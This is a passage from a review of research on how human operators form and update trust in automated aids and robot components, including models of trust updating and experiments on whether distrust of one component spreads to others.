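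Individual students differed a lot, though. For 83% of them, one model fitted clearly better than the rest. Among these students, the simple or the two-kernel delta rule fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. Others seemed to keep their estimate until it looked wrong and then change it abruptly, and some showed no learning. The formal Bayesian version of the equal-weight tally fitted best for at most 9% in any condition.

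The students also had nothing to do except classify ships. An operator who is steering a robot through smoke may stop updating their estimate of its reliability and keep using an old one. Their behavior would then look much like that of the students who didn't learn.

### Deciding after a handful of observations

In those experiments, the researchers decided when to ask for an estimate. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) let people choose how long to watch. Twenty students in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the arm was. Its reliability then changed or stayed the same. The students pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident about the new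 level. They then said whether reliability had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

The median student was confident after five to seven picks, depending on the condition. Students' answers were right 67% of the time when reliability had changed by 50 percentage points, 48% when it had changed by 25, and 36% when it hadn't changed. A student guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. Students who watched for longer tended to be right more often.

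Furuya and colleagues compared these results with what somebody could achieve by counting successes over the same number of picks. Here are six of their nine conditions:

| Reliability before and after | Counting | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, then 75% | 99.5% | 63% |
| 50%, then 75% | 83% | 50% |
| 75%, then 50% | 94% | 54% |
| 25% throughout | 36% | 45% |
| 50% throughout | 31% | 23% |
| 75% throughout | 31% | 40% |

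They conclude that people do worse than basic probability would allow. That is true when the arm's reliability changed, but when it stayed the same, the students did better than counting in two of the three conditions. The benchmark also favors counting somewhat, because it treats four or more successes in six picks as detecting a rise from 50%, yet an arm that stayed at 50% would produce that result 34% of the time. The safer conclusion is that six picks are too few for anyone to detect a change reliably, and that the students felt confident anyway.

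Smaller changes take much longer to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalysed data from 60 people who monitored aids that could lose 5% or 10% of their reliability without warning. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer, up to 100 trials. They were less likely to report a small loss if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%.

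Counting errors would produce the opposite result. A fall in reliability from 90% to 85% adds five errors to the ten expected in 100 trials, and a fall from 75% to 70% adds five to the expected 25. Chance variation is smaller for the better aid, with a standard deviation of 3 errors instead of 4.3, so its decline should be easier to spot. Perhaps people who are used to a good aid dismiss a few extra errors as bad luck.

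### Machines that get better or worse

Some machines improve in use through software updates and machine learning. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested whether trust rises with reliability. People viewed 300 images of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and judged which colour was more common in each. An aid recommended an answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others.

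Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, with 49 new people, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth of six blocks. This time trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues infer that trust is hard to rebuild after a bad start, and they advise against introducing an aid until it is reliable enough.

Some details don't fit that explanation well. People whose aid improved from 50% became more accurate as it improved, so they were apparently following its advice while reporting less and less trust in it. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid.

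Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, again tested aids that started at 50% or 100% reliability, this time with 80 people who answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Trust didn't change significantly in either group, so the earlier fall in trust with an improving aid did not reappear. Reliance, measured by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own, tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the declining one. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the two differed significantly from each other.

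Neither study told people which answers were correct. Because the images were so close to even, people could judge the aid by little except whether it agreed with their own uncertain impression. The students classifying ships were told the right answer every time, and their estimates of the aid's reliability rose and fell with its actual reliability. Feedback is the obvious explanation for the difference, though none of these experiments compared people with and without it. Our operator gets immediate feedback on the gripper but hardly any on the thermal sensor, and so may learn how reliable the gripper is while only forming an opinion about the sensor.

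Operators' trust in a real robot can also depend on their own actions. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a robot's autonomy less reliable at different points in a run. The drops affected participants' trust and how often and when they switched control modes. But in a statistical analysis of many factors, trust was more closely tied to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance.

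### What people were told beforehand

Operators usually start with some expectations. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, gave participants an aid that was 75% reliable and told them it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Participants used the aid while doing a second task, over two days in one experiment and four days in the other.

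At the start, participants expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% were no different from the true figure, but those told 60% still underestimated the aid's reliability at the end of each experiment. Despite these differences, the three groups used the aid to much the same extent.

If a manufacturer understated a robot's reliability to keep operators alert, this evidence suggests that they would form a lasting poor opinion of the robot but use it no differently. Overstating reliability looks less harmful, but only because this aid failed on a quarter of trials, which let operators correct the error within a day. Someone who is told that a part fails once in a million missions, when it actually fails once in 10,000, will probably never see a failure and so never learn that the figure was wrong.

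### The Beta model of trust

The delta rule describes estimates of reliability. For trust itself, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. We can call them a and b. Roughly, a stands for the operator's accumulated good experience and b for the bad, and predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

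trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to b. The starting values of a and b represent the operator's attitude before the first trial.

Suppose an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and the weights are w_s = 2 and w_f = 5. These values are invented, but the ratio of the weights matches an example in the paper.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
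|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Success | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Success | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Failure | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
| Success | 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Success | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |

The one failure costs 0.23 of trust, and it takes 15 successes in a row to win that back.

Failures weigh more than successes here for two reasons. One is surprise, as with the delta rule. Even if the two weights were equal, a failure would change trust more than a success whenever trust was above 0.5. The other is that w_f is larger than w_s, which lowers this threshold. At the start of the example, the threshold is one third.

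The unequal weights have a lasting consequence. If the machine's reliability stays at r, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights this is r, so trust would end up perfectly calibrated. With weights of 2 and 5, trust in a 90% reliable machine settles at 0.78. This is one way operators could keep undertrusting a good machine no matter how long they use it.

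Each new event also changes trust less as a and b grow. After 100 trials with the 90% reliable machine, a would be about 188 and b about 52, so one more failure would lower trust by less than 0.02.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. In each trial, the participant steered four drones while a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable checked the drones' images for threats. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for the detector's failures than for its successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which the researchers had simplified to use only the detector's performance.

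That accuracy depended partly on how often people rated their trust. The model received each person's first ten trust ratings and then another after every ten trials. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model also didn't fit everyone well. Guo and Yang call those it fitted well "Bayesian decision makers", those whose trust swung up and down "oscillators", and those who hardly trusted the drones at any point "disbelievers".

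The Beta model does not discount old experience, an assumption that fit the students classifying ships badly. It probably worked better in the drone study because the drones' reliability stayed constant, while the ship aid's mostly didn't. Guo and Yang list constant ability among their model's assumptions. If a machine works well for months and then deteriorates, a Beta learner would take a long time to lose trust in it, while a two-kernel learner might lose trust after two failures. This difference matters a great deal for safety, and because people differ, a design that assumes one kind of learner will be wrong about many of its users.

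### Two failures can cost different amounts of trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) shows that people distinguish between a machine's failures, which all the models so far count as the same event. The study's 75 participants saw 150 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen, each shown beside a similar new one. On each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw an aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials.

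The average change in trust depended on all three steps (two combinations were too rare to analyse):

| Person's first choice | Aid | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When only the aid's advice differed, bad advice changed trust about three times as much as good advice. Much of this could be surprise. Average trust at the end was about 71, and at that level a delta rule with no extra weight on failures would give a ratio of about 2.4. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1, which leaves some room for an extra penalty but not a large one. (This treats a trust rating as if it were an estimate of reliability, so it is only a rough check.)

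People who first chose correctly and then received bad advice lost 5.0 points of trust if their final choice was wrong, but only 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. There was no clear outcome bias when the aid was right.

People also judged the aid against their own performance (a contrast effect). Good advice raised their trust more when their own first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when their first choice had been right, but that difference could have been due to chance.

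Both effects would distort an operator's opinion of a robot's parts. If the thermal sensor misses a survivor but the camera finds them, the mission ends well and the operator may largely forgive the sensor. Yet the miss says as much about the sensor's reliability as one that ended in a death. Parts with good backups would then tend to get more trust than they deserve. Contrast would lead the operator to favour parts that do what the operator cannot, such as finding the robot's position in the dark, over a planner whose routes the operator could have drawn.

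### From one machine to a whole system

People tend to underestimate the reliability of a single imperfect aid they have used, and to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. The two errors don't necessarily cancel. Suppose a robot needs all of its parts to work, each part has a reliability of 0.95, and the operator has learned to think of each as 0.90. The table shows how reliable the operator would think the whole robot is if they multiplied these estimates or averaged them.

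| Parts | True reliability | Multiplying | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

An operator who averages happens to be almost exactly right about a robot with two parts. With five parts, the same operator undertrusts every part and overtrusts the robot. The operator would take over from the gripper too readily, but would also send the robot on missions it is likely to fail. An operator who multiplies would undertrust both the parts and the robot, and more so with every part added.

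Some operators may ignore the parts and remember only how many missions succeeded. They would then be treating the robot as a single aid, and the experiments with single aids suggest that they would underestimate its reliability. They would also learn slowly, because each mission provides only one outcome, however many parts were involved. With five parts, the robot would typically succeed in 15 or 16 of 20 missions, and 15 successes are compatible with any true reliability from about 0.51 to 0.91.

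## When one component fails, do operators lose trust in the others?

An operator who has watched the search robot's gripper drop three blocks in a row has reason to trust the gripper less. The operator may also trust the thermal sensor less, even though it has made no mistakes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied whether this happens, with conflicting results.

### What the two hypotheses predict

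Component-specific and system-wide trust predict different changes in how the operator treats the sensor after the gripper drops its blocks:

| Measure | Component-specific trust | System-wide trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating of the sensor | No change | Falls |
| Agreement with its output | No change | Falls |
| Time spent checking it | No change, or falls | Rises |

Operators could spend less time checking the other components even if they lose trust only in the one that failed, because their attention is limited. For example, an operator who starts watching the gripper closely after it fails has less time to check the sensor.

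People often underrate a good aid even when it is the only one they use, so a low rating for a working sensor doesn't show that a faulty gripper lowered it. To test for that effect, researchers need a comparison group that rates the same sensor when all the other parts work.

The label "system-wide trust" can also mislead. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) applies it whenever a failure in one component affects trust in another. If a gripper failure lowered an operator's trust rating by 40 points for the gripper and 2 points for the sensor, that would count as system-wide trust, although the operator clearly tells the two apart.

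### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray published two early studies of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Lopez and colleagues describe it, the plant had three subsystems, and participants could run each one by hand or leave it on automatic. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Trust in the faulty subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same, as the component-specific hypothesis predicts.

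Muir and Moray, who also used a simulated pasteuriser, found in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. By analogy, our operator might trust the gripper's gentle mode less after its forceful mode drops a block, but still trust the radio link.

Whether people chose automatic or manual control depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had operators of the simulated plant rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Broadly, people leave a task to the machine when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and take over when it doesn't. For example, an operator who rates the gripper's automation at 60 out of 100 will probably leave it on automatic if they rate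 their own remote handling at 40, but take over if they rate it at 80.

Lee modelled how people's use of the three automatic controllers changed from trial to trial. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards automatic or manual control together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, so trust and self-confidence alone explained less than these figures. In another of Lee's experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, so researchers can use frequent monitoring as a sign of lost trust.

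Self-confidence may also affect whether operators who lose trust in a component use it less. Our operator can take over the gripper but can't see heat through rubble. Even if the dropped blocks lowered their trust in the thermal sensor, they might keep using it because they have no alternative.

### Two, four and eight gauges

A series of experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues, beginning in 2009, suggested the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could follow or ignore. The two aids differed in reliability. Depending on the condition, an aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues,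 2016).

Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both gauges into one overall estimate of reliability rather than judging each gauge separately. Someone who did this with a perfect aid and a 75% reliable one would rate both at about 87.5%, undertrusting the perfect aid and overtrusting the faulty one by the same amount.

With only two gauges, though, the faulty aid was half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also dropped the flying task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Participants still lost trust in the reliable aids. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (2014), report that this happened even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability.

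*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but their agreement with the aids was still largely system-wide.

The result with full information is the hardest to explain as sensible caution. Someone who sees one of two similar instruments fail has reason to suspect the other, at least until it has worked without failure for a while. But if the experimenter has already said that the other aid is perfect, the failure gives participants no reason to trust that aid less, unless they don't believe the experimenter.

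*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Rice and colleagues report that people still treated the aids as a group, even though one bad aid should have done little harm because someone who averaged all eight would rate each at about 96%.

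The effect also appears with drones. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, people trusted and used the other one less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

Winter and colleagues note that participants in the gauge experiments all came from one university. Experienced operators may differ. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes fighter pilots who kept trusting reliable drones even when another drone was unreliable.

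### Why false alarms spread more distrust than misses

The eight-gauge experiment also compared false alarms with misses, using the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence, which Joachim Meyer drew in papers of 2001 and 2004. Suppose a gauge shows a real failure on 50 of 100 checks, and its aid makes 30 errors (the figures are invented):

| The aid's errors | Alarms | False alarms | Silences | Misses |
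|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 false alarms | 80 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 misses | 20 | 0 | 80 | 30 |

Both aids are 70% reliable, but operators should respond to them in opposite ways. If the aid raises false alarms, they should check each alarm and assume all is well when there is none, but if it misses failures, they should act on every alarm and check for failures when there is no alarm. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, a study of 88 people doing a simulated flight task, treats trust in signals and trust in their absence as two types of trust.

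Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used the same eight-gauge design in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. They report that false alarms and misses from one gauge both affected how people used the seven perfect aids, and that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. After false alarms from one gauge, people were less inclined to act on alarms from the others (compliance) or to accept their silence (reliance). If people had kept compliance and reliance separate, false alarms would have reduced only compliance with the other aids, and misses would have reduced only reliance on them.

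A plausible reason is that false alarms are harder to overlook than misses. Each false alarm interrupts the operator and prompts an unnecessary check, whereas a miss can go unnoticed unless the operator reads the gauge. Operators who get used to checking after false alarms may also start checking gauges that haven't raised an alarm.

*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found that people agreed with an aid's next correct recommendation 80% of the time after it raised a false alarm, compared with 95% after a miss. Obvious errors also reduced later agreement more than subtle ones. These figures concern trust in the aid that made the error, not whether distrust spreads to other aids. Ross also notes that earlier research had usually found misses more damaging, so which error does more damage may depend on how visible each is, since a miss that ends in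 a crash would be hard to overlook.

### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

In another group of studies, people only imagined a failure. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to picture a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop by mistake and the pilot explains that the automation controlling them has failed. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens on a scale from −3 to +3.

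Rice and colleagues repeated this with 94 Americans. They then gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full, and asked them to rate the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. In *System Wide Trust* (2016), Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people, half from India and half from the United States. They also asked about trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the mechanics and the airline's chief executive.

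Average trust was lower after the failure in every survey. The table gives the effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variance in ratings that the failure accounts for after excluding variance due to the other factors.

| Story | Respondents | Effect of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks, Europe | 98 | 0.09 |
| Oxygen masks, US | 94 | 0.37 |
| Fuel light, US | 120 | 0.33 |
| Oxygen masks, India and US | 392 | 0.21 |
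| The same, leaving out the masks | 392 | 0.18 |

Only the last row isolates the loss of trust that spread beyond the failed device, because all the other rows include that device. If the rating of the masks alone fell by 4 points, the average over five devices would still fall by 0.8. When Mehta and Rice excluded the masks from the analysis, they found that trust in the other devices and in the people had also fallen.

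It is unclear whether the respondents made a mistake, because the failure was almost the only evidence they had. Somebody monitoring gauges can see that an aid has been right 50 times in a row, but the respondents had no such record for the landing gear or the antilock brakes.

Suppose one airline in ten maintains its planes badly, and that oxygen masks drop by mistake ten times as often on those planes. After one such drop, the chance that a passenger is on a badly maintained plane rises from 10% to 53%. It would then be reasonable to trust the landing gear, the mechanics and the chief executive less. Poor maintenance is a common cause that could link the failed device to the others, though Winter and colleagues call it partly illogical to assume that they are related. The surveys can't distinguish this reasoning from a bias.

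In both American studies, Rice and colleagues also asked people how negatively they feel when automated devices fail. The answers accounted for 21% of the variance in the loss of trust in the plane's other devices, and 18% for the car's. But the researchers calculated each person's loss by subtracting that person's rating from the average of the group that read about no failure, so somebody who had never trusted such devices would seem to have lost trust.

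Mehta and Rice asked how people felt about the story. Among Americans, the failure had no clear effect on trust in the other devices or in the people once the analysis controlled for these feelings. Among Indians, the effect on trust in the devices shrank by about half. Mehta and Rice conclude that people based their trust on emotion. But the feelings and the trust ratings came from the same questionnaire, and passengers who thought the plane was unsafe would probably feel bad as a result.

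### Two aids of different quality

Ross studied people who did have a record to learn from, in a task close to our operator's. Participants watched video from two unmanned ground vehicles searching an office building for terrorists, civilians and bombs. An aid for each feed recommended an answer, which the participant could accept or ignore. Each aid was either 75% or 95% reliable, and nobody told the participants which. They judged 60 clips per feed in ten minutes.

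The analysis covers 329 people. Some had two good aids, some two poor ones, some one of each, and a control group had none. Ross also told participants that their aids were either two students, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each aid on a nine-point scale.

People who had one good aid and one poor one could tell them apart. They rated the good aid 6.84 on average and the poor one 6.02, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also agreed with the good aid more often, 83% of the time compared with 77%. The agreement rates are weaker evidence that people could tell the aids apart, because someone who ignored both aids but was usually right would still agree more often with the good one.

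To find out whether the aids affected each other, Ross compared these ratings with those of people whose two aids were equally reliable:

| Described as | Good aid, other also good | Good aid, other poor | Poor aid, other also poor | Poor aid, other good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.65 | 7.21 | 5.40 | 6.30 |
| Different robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.15 |
| Same-type robots | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 5.67 |
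| All | 7.07 | 6.84 | 5.59 | 6.03 |

On average, a poor companion lowered trust in the good aid by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance. This average combines opposite results. Trust in the good robots fell by 0.6 or 0.7 of a point beside a poor robot, while trust in the good "student" rose by more than half a point beside a poor one. Only the drop for different robots was statistically significant.

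Poor aids also got higher trust ratings when the other aid was good. The increase was 0.24 standard deviations overall and was largest for student aids. Each type of aid had only about 33 people in each condition, so the differences between students and robots need replication.

People agreed with the good aid 85% of the time when the other aid was also good and 83% of the time when the other was poor, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Trust in the good aid showed no clear drop overall. Pairing the poor aid with a good one raised overall trust in it but didn't change how often people agreed with it. The drop in agreement and the rise in trust only just reached significance in one-sided tests, so neither is strong evidence by itself.

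Ross didn't find Lee's link between self-confidence and use of automation. The correlation between self-confidence and agreement was only 0.08. This may be because Ross asked about self-confidence once, at the end, while Lee tracked it as people worked.

### Partial pull-down and partial discrimination

The two hypotheses are better seen as the ends of a scale. In Ross's experiment, people with two good aids rated them 1.48 points higher than people with two poor aids rated theirs. If trust were purely component-specific, people with one good aid and one poor aid would also rate the good one 1.48 points higher. If trust were purely system-wide, they would rate both the same. They actually rated the good aid 0.81 points higher, which is 55% of the 1.48-point difference.

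A simple way to describe this is

trust in a component = (1 − s) × trust based on its own record + s × average trust in all components

where s is 0 for component-specific trust and 1 for system-wide trust. Ross's overall averages give an s of about 0.45. It isn't a constant of human nature, because the same calculation gives about 0.27 for the students and 0.70 for the different robots. Lee and Moray's plant would be near 0, and Keller and Rice's description of their two gauges would put them near 1.

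Other experiments also found that a loss of trust in one component partly spreads to the others. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2016 drone study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, in which people received feedback on every drone. They no longer trusted all the drones equally, but one unreliable drone still lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

In a study by Lopez and colleagues, 82 people used a simulated smart home with lights in four rooms. When one assistant controlled all the lights and one room became unreliable, trust ratings changed for all four rooms, but people reduced their use of automation only in the unreliable room. Whether trust appeared system-wide or component-specific therefore depended on whether it was measured by ratings or by use.

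Some mixing is good statistical practice when the components are alike and their records are short, because the failures of one are then evidence about the others. As each component builds up its own record, s should fall towards 0. Operators are wrong to keep s high after a long record, or when they have been given reliable figures, as in the four-gauge experiment.

For our robot, an s of 0.45 would make the operator underrate good parts and overrate bad ones. If the operator's experience of each part matched its actual success rate in the first table of this report, where the average is 0.90, they would rate sensing at 0.94 instead of 0.98 and the gripper at 0.79 instead of 0.70. Undertrusting the sensor would lead to some unnecessary checks, but an operator who overtrusts the gripper could let it lift a block over a survivor.

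## What decides whether a loss of trust spreads?

If the gripper drops a block, whether the operator should trust the thermal sensor less depends on what the two parts have in common and how much the operator already knows about the sensor. Probability theory gives exact answers for simple cases, and these help in judging the factors researchers have tested, including feedback, separate voices and expertise.

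### When distrust should spread

Suppose the robot has two grippers from the same batch. Half of all batches are good, with a gripper reliability of 0.99, and half are bad, with a gripper reliability of 0.80. Before either gripper has lifted anything, the operator should expect a reliability of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895 from each.

The left gripper then drops its first block. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the operator's opinion of the right gripper should change:

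1. A gripper from a good batch drops a block with probability 0.01, and one from a bad batch with probability 0.20.
2. Both kinds of batch are equally common, so the chance of a good batch and a drop is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the chance of a bad batch and a drop is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.
3. Given the drop, the chance that the batch is good is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.10), or about 0.048.
4. The expected reliability of the right gripper is therefore 0.048 × 0.99 + 0.952 × 0.80, or about 0.81.

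The right gripper hasn't done anything yet, but the operator should already trust it less.

Now suppose the right gripper has also lifted 50 blocks without dropping any. A good gripper does that with probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, and a bad one with probability 0.80⁵⁰ = 0.000014. Multiplying these by the figures from the second step gives 0.0030 for a good batch and 0.0000014 for a bad one. The batch is almost certainly good, the expected reliability of the right gripper is 0.99, and the left gripper's drop was probably bad luck. Shorter records give results in between:

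| Lifts by the right gripper, no drops | Chance that the batch is good | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 78% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 99.95% | 0.99 |

It takes about 14 successful lifts to bring the operator back to the original 0.895.

Operators seldom know whether two parts share a batch, a supplier or a piece of software. If the chance that they do is c, and parts from different batches are unrelated, the expected reliability of the right gripper after the left one's first drop is

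c × 0.81 + (1 − c) × 0.895

This is 0.85 when c is 0.5 and 0.89 when c is 0.1. A little distrust should therefore spread between parts that only might be related.

The calculation also assumes that a part's reliability stays the same. If the left gripper dropped its block because dust had just got into the robot, the operator has good reason to worry about the right gripper too, despite its 50 successful lifts.

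### When one bad part should stop everything

Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. If one becomes unreliable, the operator should stop using the others too, even if they have never failed. Similarly, if the radio link keeps dropping out and the robot can't search without it, the operator should bring the robot back, however good its thermal sensor is.

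This decision about use doesn't require a loss of trust in the other parts. The operator can switch off the thermal sensor while certain that it works. A researcher who recorded only what people used would wrongly conclude that distrust had spread. Most of the experiments avoid this problem because their components do separate jobs. For instance, a faulty aid on one gauge doesn't prevent anyone from using the aid on another.

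### Feedback, time and workload

In Walliser, de Visser and Shaw's drone study, clear feedback on each part reduced the spread of distrust between parts but did not stop it. The feedback would soon have stopped the spread if operators had reasoned as in the gripper example, so they apparently used each part's record but gave it too little weight.

Longer experience with a system may help keep a loss of trust in one component from spreading to others. Lopez and colleagues know of only three studies that ran over several days and sessions: Lee and Moray's two pasteurisation experiments, and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000. All three found component-specific trust, which few other studies have. That fits the Bayesian account, in which a component's long record outweighs a failure elsewhere. But these studies also differed from the gauge experiments in other ways, and Lopez and colleagues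 call the effect of exposure untested.

They also suggest that workload matters. Studies that found system-wide trust often imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, any of which could leave people too busy to keep track of each component. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because distrust still spread in the four-gauge experiment, which had no flying task. Even if workload contributes, the problem is no less serious for our operator, who will be busiest during an actual rescue.

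### Different shapes and different voices

Designers may not be able to stop a loss of trust from spreading just by making the parts look different. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Kluck and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of four drones. Half of the people had similar-looking drones, and the other half had drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups showed system-wide trust, in their ratings and in how often they followed the drones' advice.

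Lopez and colleagues think people noticed the differences but still considered each machine "just another UAV" (uncrewed aerial vehicle). That would be reasonable, because colour doesn't indicate whether two drones run the same recognition software, and if they do, a failure in one is evidence about the other. In the Bayesian account, appearance would matter only if it changed what people believe about how the machines are related.

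Lopez and colleagues tried voices instead, in their smart-home experiment. One group of students had a single voice assistant for all four rooms, and the other had a separate assistant, with its own name and voice, for each. Students could also set the lights by hand. Everything worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights were only 60% reliable. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each phase:

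| Group and room | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

The small fall in the last row was not statistically significant. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust, because trust in the three good rooms changed only in the group with one voice. But students in that group trusted the good rooms more after the living room began to fail, which is the opposite of the pull-down effect. A bad part can make good ones look better by comparison, as it seemed to do for the "student" aids in Ross's experiment.

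Another explanation is that the students were still learning. They delegated each room on only about a third of trials and heard from an assistant only when they had delegated, so they had received about four reports per room before the first rating. By the second rating, they had received roughly 17 to 25 more reports on each of the good rooms, all of them successes. Trust in a perfect assistant would probably rise with that much experience even if nothing else failed.

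If so, the result for four voices is ambiguous. Trust in the good rooms may have stayed flat because nothing spread to them, or because distrust from the living room cancelled out a rise. The experiment lacked a third group whose lights all kept working, which would have distinguished the two explanations. The three good rooms also worked perfectly throughout, so the students with one voice ended up closer to the truth, at 65, than those with four voices, at 42. Lopez and colleagues mention better calibration as a possible explanation but prefer system-wide trust.

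The voices had no clear effect on what people did. Use of automation in the good rooms rose from about 34% to 51% of trials with one voice and hardly changed with four, but the groups did not reliably differ in how use shifted between rooms. These results are too weak to justify giving each of the robot's parts its own voice.

### One machine that does different jobs

People may find it easier to judge components separately when they do different jobs. Muir and Moray's pasteuriser study fits this idea only partly, and the spread of distrust there may have depended on whether two functions belonged to the same device.

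In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with one simulated AI assistant that did three unrelated jobs. It spotted grammatical errors with 30% accuracy, planned day trips with 60% accuracy and answered questions about pictures with 90% accuracy. The 240 participants did ten trials of each job, in an order that varied from person to person. On each trial they answered themselves or delegated to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

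People's estimates partly carried over from one job to the next. For each 10-point increase in the final estimate on one job, the first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished one job at 80% would therefore start the next about 12 points higher than someone who finished at 40%.

Part of that link could come from personality, since people who generally trust automation gave higher estimates at the start of every job. But the order of the jobs was random, and when the analysis left out people's beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on one job also predicted their first estimate on the next. This suggests that experience itself carried over. Once the analysis included those beliefs, actual accuracy made no further difference, so it seems to have affected the estimates by changing people's beliefs.

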